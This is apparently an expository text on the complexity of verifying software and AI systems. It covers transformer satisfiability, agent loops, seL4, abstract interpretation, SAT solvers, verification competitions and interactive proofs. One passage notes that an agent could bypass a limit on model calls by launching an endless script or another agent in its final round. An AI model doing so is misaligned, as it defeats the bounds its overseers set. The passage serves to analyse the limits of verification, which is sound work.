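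Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network with exact numbers can simulate a Turing machine, because one exact number can hold an unlimited stack. If the decimal digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 stands for the symbol 1, the number q = 0.3113 stores the stack 1, 0, 0, 1. To put a 0 on top, the network divides q by ten and adds 0.1, which gives 0.13113. To read the top symbol, it calculates ReLU(10q − 2) − ReLU(10q − 3), which is 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if the first digit is 1. To remove the top symbol, it multiplies q by ten and subtracts the first digit.

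Two such numbers can serve as two stacks, and a program with two unlimited stacks can imitate a Turing machine, as we saw with the recursive threads. So no algorithm can tell, for every recurrent network with exact numbers, whether the network will ever produce a given output.

Real computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits. A typical 64-bit number has about 16 decimal digits, so the stack would overflow after about 16 symbols. A recurrent network that remembers h numbers of b bits each has at most 2^(hb) configurations, so a search can determine whether any sequence of inputs leads to an unsafe output. The question is therefore decidable and in PSPACE. It is also PSPACE-complete, because ReLUs can imitate logic gates, which lets a small network carry out the steps of any machine with limited memory.

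### Transformers

A transformer reads a whole sequence of symbols at once. It keeps a list of numbers for each position and updates it layer by layer, using *attention heads* to collect information from other positions. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a text and accept or reject it, and ask how hard it is to tell whether such a transformer accepts at least one text. Verification questions often take this form. For example, to verify that a spam filter blocks every message containing a certain link, one has to show that no message with that link gets through.

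With exact numbers, the problem is undecidable. The proof uses a tiling problem that no algorithm can solve in every case. The task is to decide whether tiles from a finite set of types can fill a triangle of some size that begins and ends with given tiles. Rules specify which types may lie side by side or one above the other. The rows of the triangle can represent successive moments in a Turing machine's run, as in the table behind Trakhtenbrot's theorem.

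Sälzer and colleagues write a triangle as a text, row after row, and build a four-layer transformer that accepts exactly the correct ones. The first two layers compute the row and column of each tile from its position in the text. The third layer checks all the rules, using one attention head for the previous tile, one for the next tile, and one for the tile in the same column of the next row. The fourth layer collects the results. The transformer therefore accepts at least one text exactly when a correct triangle exists.

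Limiting the precision of the numbers doesn't make the problem decidable if the limit may grow with the text. Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem remains undecidable even when the number of bits grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, because that many bits are enough to write down positions in the text. The same is true of the linear bounded automaton, whose memory also grows with its input.

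| Restriction | Is any text accepted? |
|---|---|
| Exact numbers, or precision that grows with the text | Undecidable |
| At most n symbols, with n in unary | NP-complete |
| At most n symbols, with n in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed-width numbers, any length of text | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. It contains EXPTIME, so the problems in the last two rows provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

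With fixed-width numbers, a transformer can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If it accepts an extremely long text, some stretch of that text can be cut without changing the result. Sälzer and colleagues use this to show that, if the codes that mark positions repeat regularly, as is common in practice, a transformer that accepts any text at all also accepts one of at most exponential length. An algorithm can therefore stop searching at that length. The search may still take impractically long, and the hardness result, which allows any kind of position code, suggests that no general method can avoid this.

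The undecidability and hardness proofs assume a form of attention that uses only the positions with the highest scores. Practical models use a smoother version called softmax, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for softmax.

### A million tokens

Language models have a limit on the length of their input, so the version with at most n symbols describes them best. A prompt consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a prompt of a million tokens takes 17 million bits. There are 2 to the power of 17 million possible prompts of that length, a number with about 5.1 million digits. By comparison, Lloyd's estimate of the total number of operations the observable universe could have performed has 121 digits.

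If prompt length is capped, searching for a harmful prompt is in NP, as is searching for an unsafe input to a ReLU network. In theory, this makes verifying one model call much easier than verifying recursive programs or recurrent networks. But the models are enormous. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, nearly 1,300 times as many as the largest network in VNN-COMP. Kimi K2, a 2025 model with published weights, has about a trillion.

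Branch and bound can check many prompts at once, so the number of prompts doesn't prove that verification is hopeless. But the transformers in the competition had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them so that verifiers could handle them. The method would have to become millions of times more scalable before it could verify much about a current language model, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

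### When the model runs in a loop

An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line:

```
1  repeat:
2      call the model on the current context
3      if the output is "done": stop
4      run the tool that the output names
5      add the result to the context
```

Each call in line 2 takes a limited amount of computation, but the number of rounds is unlimited. The context has a maximum length, but an agent with access to files can store information in them and read it later. If the storage can grow without limit, it can serve as a Turing machine's tape, and the model only has to follow the machine's table of rules. No algorithm can then decide for every such agent whether it will ever run a particular command. With a disk of fixed size, the question is decidable, but only in principle.

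Limiting the number of rounds also makes the question finite, and the whole-system counter that Melo and colleagues propose sets such a limit. In an earlier paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues suggest a limit of something like 2⁸⁰ steps, which they regard as tractable, rather than 2 to the power of a million. But a single run of 2⁸⁰ steps, with one sequence of inputs, would take two weeks at the speed we assumed earlier.

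The inputs are a bigger problem than the length of the run. Each tool result is a new input, and a verifier has to consider every result the tool could return. If an agent makes 1,000 model calls and reads a 10-kilobyte web page after each, the pages contain 80 million bits, several times as many as the million-token prompt. A limit on model calls also doesn't cover the programs an agent starts. In its last permitted round, the agent could launch a script that runs for ever, or another agent with its own call counter.

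Engineers can sometimes verify an endless loop by checking a single step. If they can find a set of safe states in which every state leads to a state in the same set, a system that starts in the set will stay there forever. The cersyve problems in VNN-COMP apply this idea to networks that control simple physical systems with two to six variables. Each problem combines the controller, the laws of motion and a proposed safe set into one network, and the verifier checks one step from every state. α,β-CROWN settled all twelve problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

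This requires an exact description of how the environment responds, which the laws of motion provide for a simple machine. An agent that works on the internet has no such description, and its state includes every file and website it can change. Some requirements can be verified without such a description. If the software in line 4 blocks every way of deleting files, one can verify that the agent never deletes any, as with the interpreter that has no delete instruction.

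### Writing down what "harmless" means

A verifier can't check that an AI system is harmless until someone has turned "harmless" into a set of inputs and a set of safe outputs.

The safeNLP problems in VNN-COMP use small networks that recognise two kinds of sentence, those asking whether the user is talking to a machine and medical questions that call for caution. The designers took sentences of these kinds and produced variations with misspellings, changed words and rephrasings. A language model turned each variation into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box that contained all the results. The specification is that the network recognises every point in the box.

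α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence anyone could write, and a new way of asking the same question may fall outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. They are exact answers about boxes, and how much they reveal about sentences depends on how well the boxes were chosen.

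Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that a specification of harm can never be complete. Young treats harm as a random variable O, whose entropy H(O) measures in bits how uncertain one is about whether a case is harmful, and treats the specification as another random variable. Young claims that if harm is at all ambiguous or dependent on context, the specification always gives less than H(O) bits of information about O.

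Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, and the assumption that harm is external to the specification. The inequality alone shows only that a specification can't give more information than H(O). It doesn't rule out a specification that removes all the uncertainty, as a rule can for a concept such as "odd number". The strict version therefore needs the assumption that harm depends on something the specification leaves out. This assumption is very plausible, but it is close to what Young wants to prove.

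Young also claims that *semantic self-verification*, the problem of determining whether a statement correctly describes its own meaning under certain constraints, is NP-complete. Young presents it as a model of an AI checking that it has understood its instructions. The paper, a short overview of ongoing research, sketches a reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable becomes an ambiguous term with two possible meanings, and each clause becomes a constraint on which meanings fit together. A consistent interpretation then exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Young reports having proved the result, but the paper contains neither a full definition of the problem nor a full proof. It also announces, without giving results, a search for easier versions of the problem and attempts to measure the entropy of harm from disagreements between people.

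Even if the result is right, it doesn't support Young's conclusion that any system that makes such judgements quickly must be using heuristics and leaving cases unchecked. Instructions with 20 ambiguous terms have about a million interpretations, which a computer can check in a moment, and several verifiers in VNN-COMP solved 3-SAT problems with 100 variables. A consistent interpretation may also be the wrong one, and computation on the text alone would not reveal that.

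An incomplete specification can still be useful if it errs on the side of caution. Young proposes hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach, regardless of what its software does. These limits block many harmless movements and don't prevent every kind of harm, but engineers can state them in numbers.

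## How real software is verified despite the worst case

Engineers have verified an operating-system kernel and a C compiler, and have proved that an airliner's flight-control software has no run-time errors. These successes are consistent with the hardness results, which concern verifiers that must be sound, complete and fast on every program in a large class. Practical methods drop one of these requirements or handle a narrower class of programs.

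### Sound, complete and fast

A verifier can easily have any two of these properties. For example, one that checks every configuration of a finite machine is sound and complete, but slow. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verifier can have all three, and calls this the "Soundness-Completeness-Tractability Trilemma".

He derives it from two results. For a guarantee that covers every possible finite configuration of hardware, he uses Trakhtenbrot's theorem. This part is right, but it doesn't depend on speed, because no algorithm can be both sound and complete here. For a single fixed environment, he uses the fact that checking specifications in a sufficiently rich logic is PSPACE-hard. His proof takes "tractable" to mean polynomial time, so this part holds if P differs from PSPACE. For some classes of program, the trilemma holds without that assumption. Checking recursive Boolean programs is EXPTIME-complete,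 so no polynomial-time verifier can be sound and complete on all of them.

The theorem behind his trilemma also includes a stronger claim, that if P differs from PSPACE, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. This doesn't follow. The assumption excludes only polynomial time, and many running times lie between polynomial and exponential, such as 2 to the power of √n. For n = 1,000, that is about three billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, whereas 2ⁿ has 302 digits. To exclude such running times, he would need something like the *exponential time hypothesis*, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

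PSPACE problems need only polynomial memory by definition, so the fixed case may require exponential time but not the explosion of memory that Gumbau Mezquita describes.

Although the trilemma is stated for any verification architecture, it applies only to verifiers that must handle a whole class of hard instances. Programs with functions but no variables, for example, have a checker that is sound, complete and fast. Designers can therefore avoid the trilemma by building systems that are easy to verify.

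### Writing the program and its proof together

*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* points out that the complexity limits apply to people as well as machines, so writing proofs by hand doesn't avoid them. But programmers can choose to write a program that has a manageable proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that has full control of the processor and keeps other programs apart. Gerwin Klein, Gernot Heiser and colleagues at the Australian research centre NICTA completed the main proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof had about 200,000 lines, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

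The kernel took about two person-years to design and write, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would need about six person-years of proof.

The main theorem is that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. The kernel therefore never crashes, uses an invalid pointer or loops forever during a call. By 2013, the team had also proved that the kernel can prevent programs from changing or reading data without permission, and that the machine code for one kind of Arm processor matches the C code. These proofs assume that the hardware works as specified.

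The team designed seL4 to make the proof easier. The kernel handles one call at a time, mostly with interrupts switched off, and leaves many decisions about memory to other programs. Much of the work went into *invariants*, which are conditions that hold before and after every kernel call. They play the same role as the safe sets for neural controllers.

Earlier testing and use had revealed 16 faults in the C code, and the verification found another 144. But the proof makes the kernel much harder to change. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year of extra proof work.

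The seL4 Foundation now maintains the kernel. The kernel's proofs have grown to more than a million lines and cover versions for Arm, Intel and RISC-V processors, though not every theorem holds for every version. The main results apply to kernels running on a single core. AI-written proofs may make such projects cheaper, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues used the same approach for CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler they tried. After about six years of processor time testing CompCert, they had found errors only in parts that the proof didn't cover.

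### Proving less about more programs

Few projects have the resources to write 20 lines of proof for each line of code. Another option is to prove a simpler property automatically and accept that the verifier will reject some programs that have it.

In many programming languages, a type checker examines a program every time a programmer compiles it, and it may reject a program that would run correctly. For example, it may reject "if 1 = 1 then 5 else 'five'" where the program needs a number, because one branch gives a piece of text. The program would never take that branch, but the checker doesn't examine which branches are possible, which is why it is fast.

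*Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, extends the idea to what a program computes. The analyser replaces exact values with a simpler description that covers them all. In *interval analysis*, this description is a lowest and a highest value. Here is a short program with the intervals on the right:

```
1  read x            x is between 0 and 10
2  y = x + 5         y is between 5 and 15
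3  a = 100 / y       safe, because y is never 0
4  d = y - x         d is between -5 and 15
5  b = 100 / d       alarm: d might be 0
```

The analyser correctly finds the division in line 3 safe. For line 4, it subtracts the largest x from the smallest y to get −5, and the smallest x from the largest y to get 15. But d is always 5, so the alarm in line 5 is false. It occurs because the analyser does not record that y depends on x. A more detailed analysis that also records differences between variables would avoid this false alarm, but it would take longer and still raise others.

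Loops need an extra technique, known as *widening*. Suppose i starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 while i is below a million. The analyser finds that i lies between 0 and 0, then between 0 and 1, then between 0 and 2. Instead of continuing for a million rounds, it tries the range "0 or more" and confirms that another round doesn't lead outside it. The loop condition then restores the upper limit of a million. Widening ensures that the analysis ends, even if the program doesn't. This is compatible with the halting theorem because the analyser may raise false alarms.

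The number of false alarms determines whether such a tool is useful. The Cousots and their colleagues built an analyser called Astrée specifically for aircraft control software, and adapted its descriptions to the calculations in that software. In 2003, it took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC to prove that the main flight-control program of the Airbus A340, with 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as divisions by zero.

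### Searching a limited number of steps

Abstract interpretation considers every run but describes the runs imprecisely. *Bounded model checking* is precise but considers only the first k steps. Armin Biere, Alessandro Cimatti, Edmund Clarke and Yunshan Zhu introduced it in 1999. The method asks whether some sequence of states makes the following formula true:

```
Init(s0) and Step(s0, s1) and ... and Step(s(k-1), sk)
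and (Bad(s0) or Bad(s1) or ... or Bad(sk))
```

Here Init(s0) means that the system can start in state s0, Step(s0, s1) means that it can go from s0 to s1, and Bad marks the forbidden states. Since each state is a row of bits, this is a SAT problem. A system with 1,000 bits and a limit of 50 steps needs 51,000 variables for the 51 states in a run. Any solution is a run that leads to a bad state, so the engineer can see what goes wrong.

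This replaces a PSPACE-complete question with an NP-complete one, but it only covers k steps. A counter that starts at zero and crashes at 1,000 passes the check for every k below 1,000. k may have to be nearly 2ⁿ to cover all runs of an n-bit machine.

A short search can still sometimes lead to a full proof, through a method called *k-induction*. Take a three-bit counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, going from 6 back to 0 and from 7 to 1, and let 7 be the only unsafe state. The counter only reaches even numbers, so it never reaches 7. A verifier that examines one step at a time can't confirm this, because 5 is safe but leads to 7. But four safe states in a row can't include 5, because the odd numbers follow the cycle 1, 3, 5, 7, so the state after them must also be safe. Since the counter's first four states are safe, all later states are too.

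Another way is to discover the invariant "the counter is even", which holds at the start and after every step. IC3, an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011, builds such invariants out of many small facts and uses a SAT solver to check each fact over a single step. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, some systems have no short invariant, and this method would fail on them. But engineers usually have a reason to think their design works, and that reason is often a short invariant.

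### Why SAT solvers often succeed

Modern SAT solvers often handle formulas with millions of variables, even though SAT is NP-complete. Most of them use *conflict-driven clause learning* (CDCL), which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah developed in the 1990s. The solver chooses a value for one variable and works out which other values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the choices that caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

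Suppose a formula with 100 variables contains the clauses "not a or b" and "not a or not b". The solver has already chosen values for 50 other variables when it sets a to true. One clause then requires b to be true and the other requires it to be false. From this one contradiction, the solver adds the clause "not a", which holds whatever the other 50 values are and rules out half of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

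Some small formulas are too hard for this method. One family states that n + 1 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only n holes. This is obviously impossible, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning these solvers use needs exponentially many steps to show it. A solver may therefore fail on such a formula with a few hundred variables, even though it may solve one from a chip design with a million.

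Researchers have proposed several reasons why industrial formulas are easier. Some of these formulas have a *backdoor*, a small set of variables whose values make the rest easy to determine. With a known backdoor of 20 variables, a solver has to try only about a million cases. Many industrial formulas also consist of clusters of variables with few links between clusters. But Nathan Mull, Daniel Fremont and Sanjit Seshia showed in 2016 that formulas with strong clusters can still require exponentially long proofs, so clustering alone can't explain why industrial formulas are easier.

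Nobody can yet look at a large formula and reliably predict how long a solver will need. Researchers were still studying the problem in September 2026, when *Proceedings of the 26th Conference on Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design* (Dutertre and Könighofer, 2026) included a paper by Shimin Zhang, Moshe Vardi, Vijay Ganesh and others on how CDCL solvers scale. Engineers who use a SAT solver therefore rely on experience with similar problems, and a small change to a design can make a fast check slow.

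### How much the tools solve

The Competition on Software Verification, SV-COMP, tests automatic verifiers on programs for which the organisers already have an expected answer. The 2026 edition had 36,402 tasks in C (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). Each run could use up to 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory. The table shows the winner's results in each category.

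| Task | Winner | Solved | Unsolved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program never reaches a forbidden function | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 6,320 | 2 |
| The program uses memory correctly | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 309 | 2 |
| Various properties of programs with several threads | Deagle | 2,513 | 607 | 4 |
| Whole numbers never exceed their allowed range | UParalizer | 6,700 | 1,518 | 0 |
| The program always ends | PROTON | 1,780 | 365 | 1 |
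| Various properties of real software, such as Linux drivers | Mopsa | 1,920 | 2,474 | 0 |

"Unsolved" includes some correct answers whose evidence no other tool could confirm. PROTON solved 83% of the tasks about termination, the question that the halting theorem is about. The result for real software is much lower, at 44%, and is probably a better guide to what an engineer can expect from a fully automatic tool.

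CPAchecker solved the most C tasks, with 21,632 solved, 14,766 unsolved and 4 wrong. UAutomizer won overall, although it solved only 16,550, left 19,842 unsolved and got 10 wrong. The scoring averages over the categories, so a tool can't win just by doing well in the largest one. It gives two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported violation, and deducts 32 for approving a faulty program and 16 for a false alarm.

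The results also show the trade-offs between methods. Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, found 10,364 proofs in 24 hours of processor time, and none were wrong. UAutomizer found 11,686, but took 200 hours and reported three faulty programs as correct. Goblint earned all its points from proofs, whereas UAutomizer also earned points for finding violations.

Infer, a tool Meta built to point programmers to likely bugs, took part in the competition without its developers' support. It scored −104,028 on a set of 6,789 correct programs (SV-COMP, 2026). Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 of them. It was not designed for this task, but the score shows that an alarm can mean very little when the tool isn't suited to the question.

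The teams could run their tools on the public tasks beforehand and fix any errors they found. The tools may therefore do worse on unfamiliar code.

Hardware verification tools have their own competition, where they check whether a circuit with a fixed number of memory bits can behave incorrectly. This is the PSPACE-complete problem of checking a graph given as a program. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025) report in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)* that each tool had an hour per problem on a machine with 16 cores.

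The tools left unsolved 86 of the 594 problems that describe circuits bit by bit, and 171 of the other 640, which describe circuits in terms of whole numbers. Problems with arrays, which model blocks of memory, were the hardest. The winner, Pono, solved 165 of the 310 array problems, whereas rIC3 solved 267 of the 330 whole-number problems without arrays. The organisers had removed more than 5,000 problems that every tool could solve within ten seconds, so these figures make hardware verification look harder than it usually is.

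Tools had to provide evidence for every counterexample, but they had to provide proofs only for the 330 bit-by-bit problems about whether the circuit could reach a bad state. Checkers rejected 9 of the 992 proofs for these problems, 23 of the 833 counterexamples in the bit-by-bit problems and 7 of the 1,180 in the whole-number problems. The competition doesn't count an answer with faulty evidence, even though the answer may be right. The SAT competition is stricter and disqualifies any solver that gives a false solution or reports that a formula with a known solution has none, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025).

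### What a million clean tests show

When no proof is available, testing can still support a statistical claim. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws N inputs independently from the same distribution. The chance that all N tests pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to e⁻ᵖᴺ when p is small. If p is 3/N, this chance is about e⁻³, or just under 5%.

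If all N tests succeed, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. This means that if the true rate were higher, all N tests would succeed less than 5% of the time. After a million tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three in a million. If one of the million tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in a million. If the programmers then fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, have to start counting again.

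This method needs no access to the code, and the number of tests doesn't depend on how many possible inputs or configurations there are. But it only limits the failure rate, so the program may still fail on a single 64-bit input, and a low rate offers no protection against someone who deliberately looks for that input. The limit also doesn't apply to inputs drawn from a different distribution, such as those from a new group of users or an unusual emergency.

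Even in ordinary use, a low failure rate may not be low enough. At three failures per million requests, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Aviation authorities generally want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish that software fails so rarely. By the 3/N rule, the software would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand copies running day and night about 340 years.

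## Checking evidence instead of analysing the program

Finding a proof is usually most of the work in verification. If the supplier of a program also supplies the proof, the user only has to check it. Evidence supplied this way is called a *certificate*, and a *checker* is a small verifier that only examines certificates. The user does not have to trust the supplier to be careful or honest, because a sound checker never accepts a false claim.

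### Finding a route and proving that it is the shortest

In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden that was 855,597 units long. Anyone with the same map data can add up the distances, so the tour is a certificate that one of this length exists. Proving that no shorter tour exists took another fourteen months, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*. By June 2003, researchers had shown that every tour is at least 855,528 units long. Closing the gap of 69 units took until May 2004, and the whole computation used about 85 years of processor time.

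Program verification has the same asymmetry. An unsafe input is a certificate that the program is unsafe, and one run can confirm it, but evidence of safety has to cover every input.

In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which a program comes with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. Their example was a packet filter, a small program that an operating system runs on each incoming network message. The system publishes the policy, for instance that a filter may read only the message and write only to its own memory. From the filter's machine code, the system computes a logical formula that is true only if the code obeys the policy. The supplier attaches a proof of that formula, and the system checks it before running the filter. If someone tampers with the code, the formula changes, and the old proof fails unless it also proves the altered code safe.

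Checking took one to three milliseconds per filter, and the filter then ran at full speed with no further safety checks. The supplier still had to find the proof, and Necula and Lee considered this the main practical difficulty. For code with loops, finding the proof includes finding invariants, such as "the counter is even" in the three-bit example.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

SAT solvers can also produce certificates. When a solver finds values that make a formula true, those values are the certificate. When it finds that there are none, it can output the clauses it learned. For each clause, such as "not a" in the earlier example, a checker repeats a short deduction to confirm that the clause follows from those before it. If every clause passes and the last one is a contradiction, the formula has no solution.

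Such a proof can be enormous because it is essentially a record of the search. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, asked whether one can divide the positive whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². This is possible for numbers up to 7,824, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 bits, less than a kilobyte. It is impossible for numbers up to 7,825, and the proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. They found the proof in about two days on 800 processor cores and published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can reconstruct it.

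*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a checker whose developers had proved it correct. Solving the problem again took 508 processor-days, converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. This check meant that nobody had to trust the solver, a much more complicated program than the checker. Someone still had to make sure that the formula correctly expressed the question about whole numbers.

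In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) observed that proofs of this size seem too long for humans to check, and he expected even longer ones soon.

### Safe programs without short certificates

The length of a proof depends on the rules it may use. Most SAT solvers fail on the pigeonhole formulas, but Stephen Cook found short proofs that these formulas have no solution by adding a rule that allows new variables to stand for combinations of the old ones. This raises the question of whether some set of rules gives short proofs for every formula without a solution.

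Cook and Robert Reckhow showed in 1979 that a proof system can give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof only if NP equals coNP. A proof counts as short if its length is at most a fixed power of the formula's length, and a checker must be able to verify it in polynomial time. With such a system, every "no" to a SAT question would have short evidence, just as every "yes" does, so the two classes would coincide. Most researchers expect them to differ. If they do, then in any proof system some safe programs without loops have no short certificate of safety.

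If every safe program with loops and n bits of memory had a short certificate, NP would equal PSPACE, which seems even less likely. But a supplier who has to attach a certificate can write a program that has a manageable proof, as the designers of seL4 did.

To get around his incompleteness theorem, Hasan recommends that each output of an AI system carry a certificate proving that it complies with the policy. This is a sensible design, but it can't avoid a gap in what a theory can prove. He defines a certificate as a proof in the checker's theory, so an output can't have a certificate if the theory can't prove that it complies.

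### Checking a sum with random questions

A verifier that can ask questions can check more claims than one that only reads a certificate. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the *sum-check protocol* around 1990. It lets a powerful but untrusted prover convince a weak verifier of how many inputs make a program crash.

Take a program that reads three bits and crashes when "(a or b) and (not a or c)" is true. Four of the eight inputs make it crash. To use the protocol, we turn the formula into a polynomial:

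```
g(a, b, c) = (a + b - ab)(1 - a + ac)
```

When a, b and c are each 0 or 1, g is 1 if the program crashes and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum of g over these eight inputs is the number of crashes. g also has a value at inputs such as a = 10, which mean neither true nor false, and the verifier uses these values to catch lies. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a prime number, here 101.

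Suppose an honest prover claims that the total is 4.

1. The prover adds up g over both values of b and both values of c, leaves a as an unknown, and sends the result, 2 + a − a². The verifier checks that this gives 2 for a = 0 and 2 for a = 1, which add up to 4. It then picks a random number for a, say 10. The polynomial gives −88, which is 13 after adding 101.
2. The prover now has to show that the sum over b and c is 13 when a = 10. It sends 21 + 72b. The values for b = 0 and b = 1 are 21 and 93, which add up to 114, or 13. The verifier picks b = 3, where the polynomial gives 35.
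3. The prover sends 52 + 32c. The two values add up to 136, or 35. The verifier picks c = 20, where the polynomial gives 86.
4. The verifier calculates g(10, 3, 20) for itself. The result is 86, so it accepts.

Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 0, which would mean the program is safe. It has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one gives a total of 4. The table shows one way it could continue if the verifier picks the same random numbers.

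| | Honest prover (claims 4) | Dishonest prover (claims 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial in a | 2 + a − a² | 2 − 3a − a² |
| Its value at a = 10 | 13 | 74 |
| Polynomial in b | 21 + 72b | 21 + 32b |
| Its value at b = 3 | 35 | 16 |
| Polynomial in c | 52 + 32c | 52 + 13c |
| Its value at c = 20 | 86 | 9 |
| Verifier's own value of g(10, 3, 20) | 86 | 86 |

The dishonest prover passes every check until the last, where 9 does not match 86. It could have escaped detection only if one of the random numbers had been a point where its false polynomial agreed with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at two points at most, and two of degree 1 at one point at most. The chance of escaping detection is therefore at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101, or about 4%.

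A larger prime makes this chance tiny. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses, the degrees add up to at most 1,200. With a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, the chance of escaping detection is below 1 in 10²⁷. The verifier reads 100 short polynomials and evaluates the formula once, while a prover that adds up every case must add about 10³⁰ terms.

The prover must not be able to predict the questions. If it knew that the verifier would pick a = 0, it could send 2 − 3a − a², which gives the correct value at 0, and answer truthfully from then on. A recording of the exchange therefore proves nothing to someone who doubts that the questions were random. In practice, developers often derive the questions from the prover's messages with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The exchange then becomes a certificate that anyone can check, as long as no prover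 can find messages that produce questions that let it cheat.

### What a weak verifier can check

An *interactive proof* is an exchange between a prover and a polynomial-time verifier that uses random numbers. The verifier accepts true claims with high probability if the prover follows the protocol, and rejects false ones with high probability whatever the prover does. IP is the class of problems with such proofs. The question "Does this program without loops avoid line L on every input?" is in IP because the answer is yes exactly when the number of inputs that reach L is zero, and sum-check can verify that number.

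Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 and proved that IP = PSPACE. To turn the game written as seven functions into arithmetic, one replaces "for every" with the product of the two possible values and "there is" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), where x and y are those values. The degrees would double with each move, so the protocol adds extra rounds to keep them low. A verifier could then check in a moment a claim about who wins the 100-variable game, which takes about 80,000 years to play out. It could also check that a machine with n bits of memory never reaches a bad state, though it could not work this out alone unless PSPACE problems are much easier than researchers think.

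The other half of the theorem, that every problem in IP is also in PSPACE, is easier to prove. A machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges and calculate the highest probability with which any prover could convince the verifier.

The theorem places no limit on the prover's computing power. Every known prover for arbitrary n-bit machines takes exponential time, so the work has moved from the verifier to the prover without becoming feasible. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 that the prover can also be efficient if it only has to prove the result of a computation that was already feasible and could be split among many processors.

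A verifier can check even more by questioning several provers who can't communicate, because it can compare their answers. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved that *MIP\* = RE*. MIP\* is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can check with several provers who share entangled quantum particles, and two provers are enough. RE is the class of semi-decidable problems, which includes the halting problem. Two such provers could therefore convince the verifier that a program halts, even if the program runs for longer than the verifier could follow.

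This is impractical because the provers need unlimited computing power and may need any amount of entanglement, and the verifier must be sure that they can't communicate. The result also falls short in theory, because verification is meant to show that a program never reaches a forbidden line. The provers can demonstrate that a program does reach one, but no such protocol can show, for every safe program, that it never will.

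### Three claims about a program's output

A certificate for an AI system might support any of three easily confused claims. Suppose someone gives 84 and 30 to a program meant to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

| Claim | Example | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The computer carried out this run correctly | The program really does output 3 | The right answer is 6 |
| This answer is right | 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 | The program may get the next pair wrong |
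| The program is right on every input | It gives the greatest common divisor of every pair | The specification may not be what the user needs |

### Proofs that a model produced an output

A company that sells access to a large model could secretly run a cheaper one. Cryptographic proofs of inference can rule this out. The company publishes a *commitment*, a fingerprint that matches only its weights but reveals nothing about them. With each output, it can then supply a proof that the committed weights produce that output from the given input.

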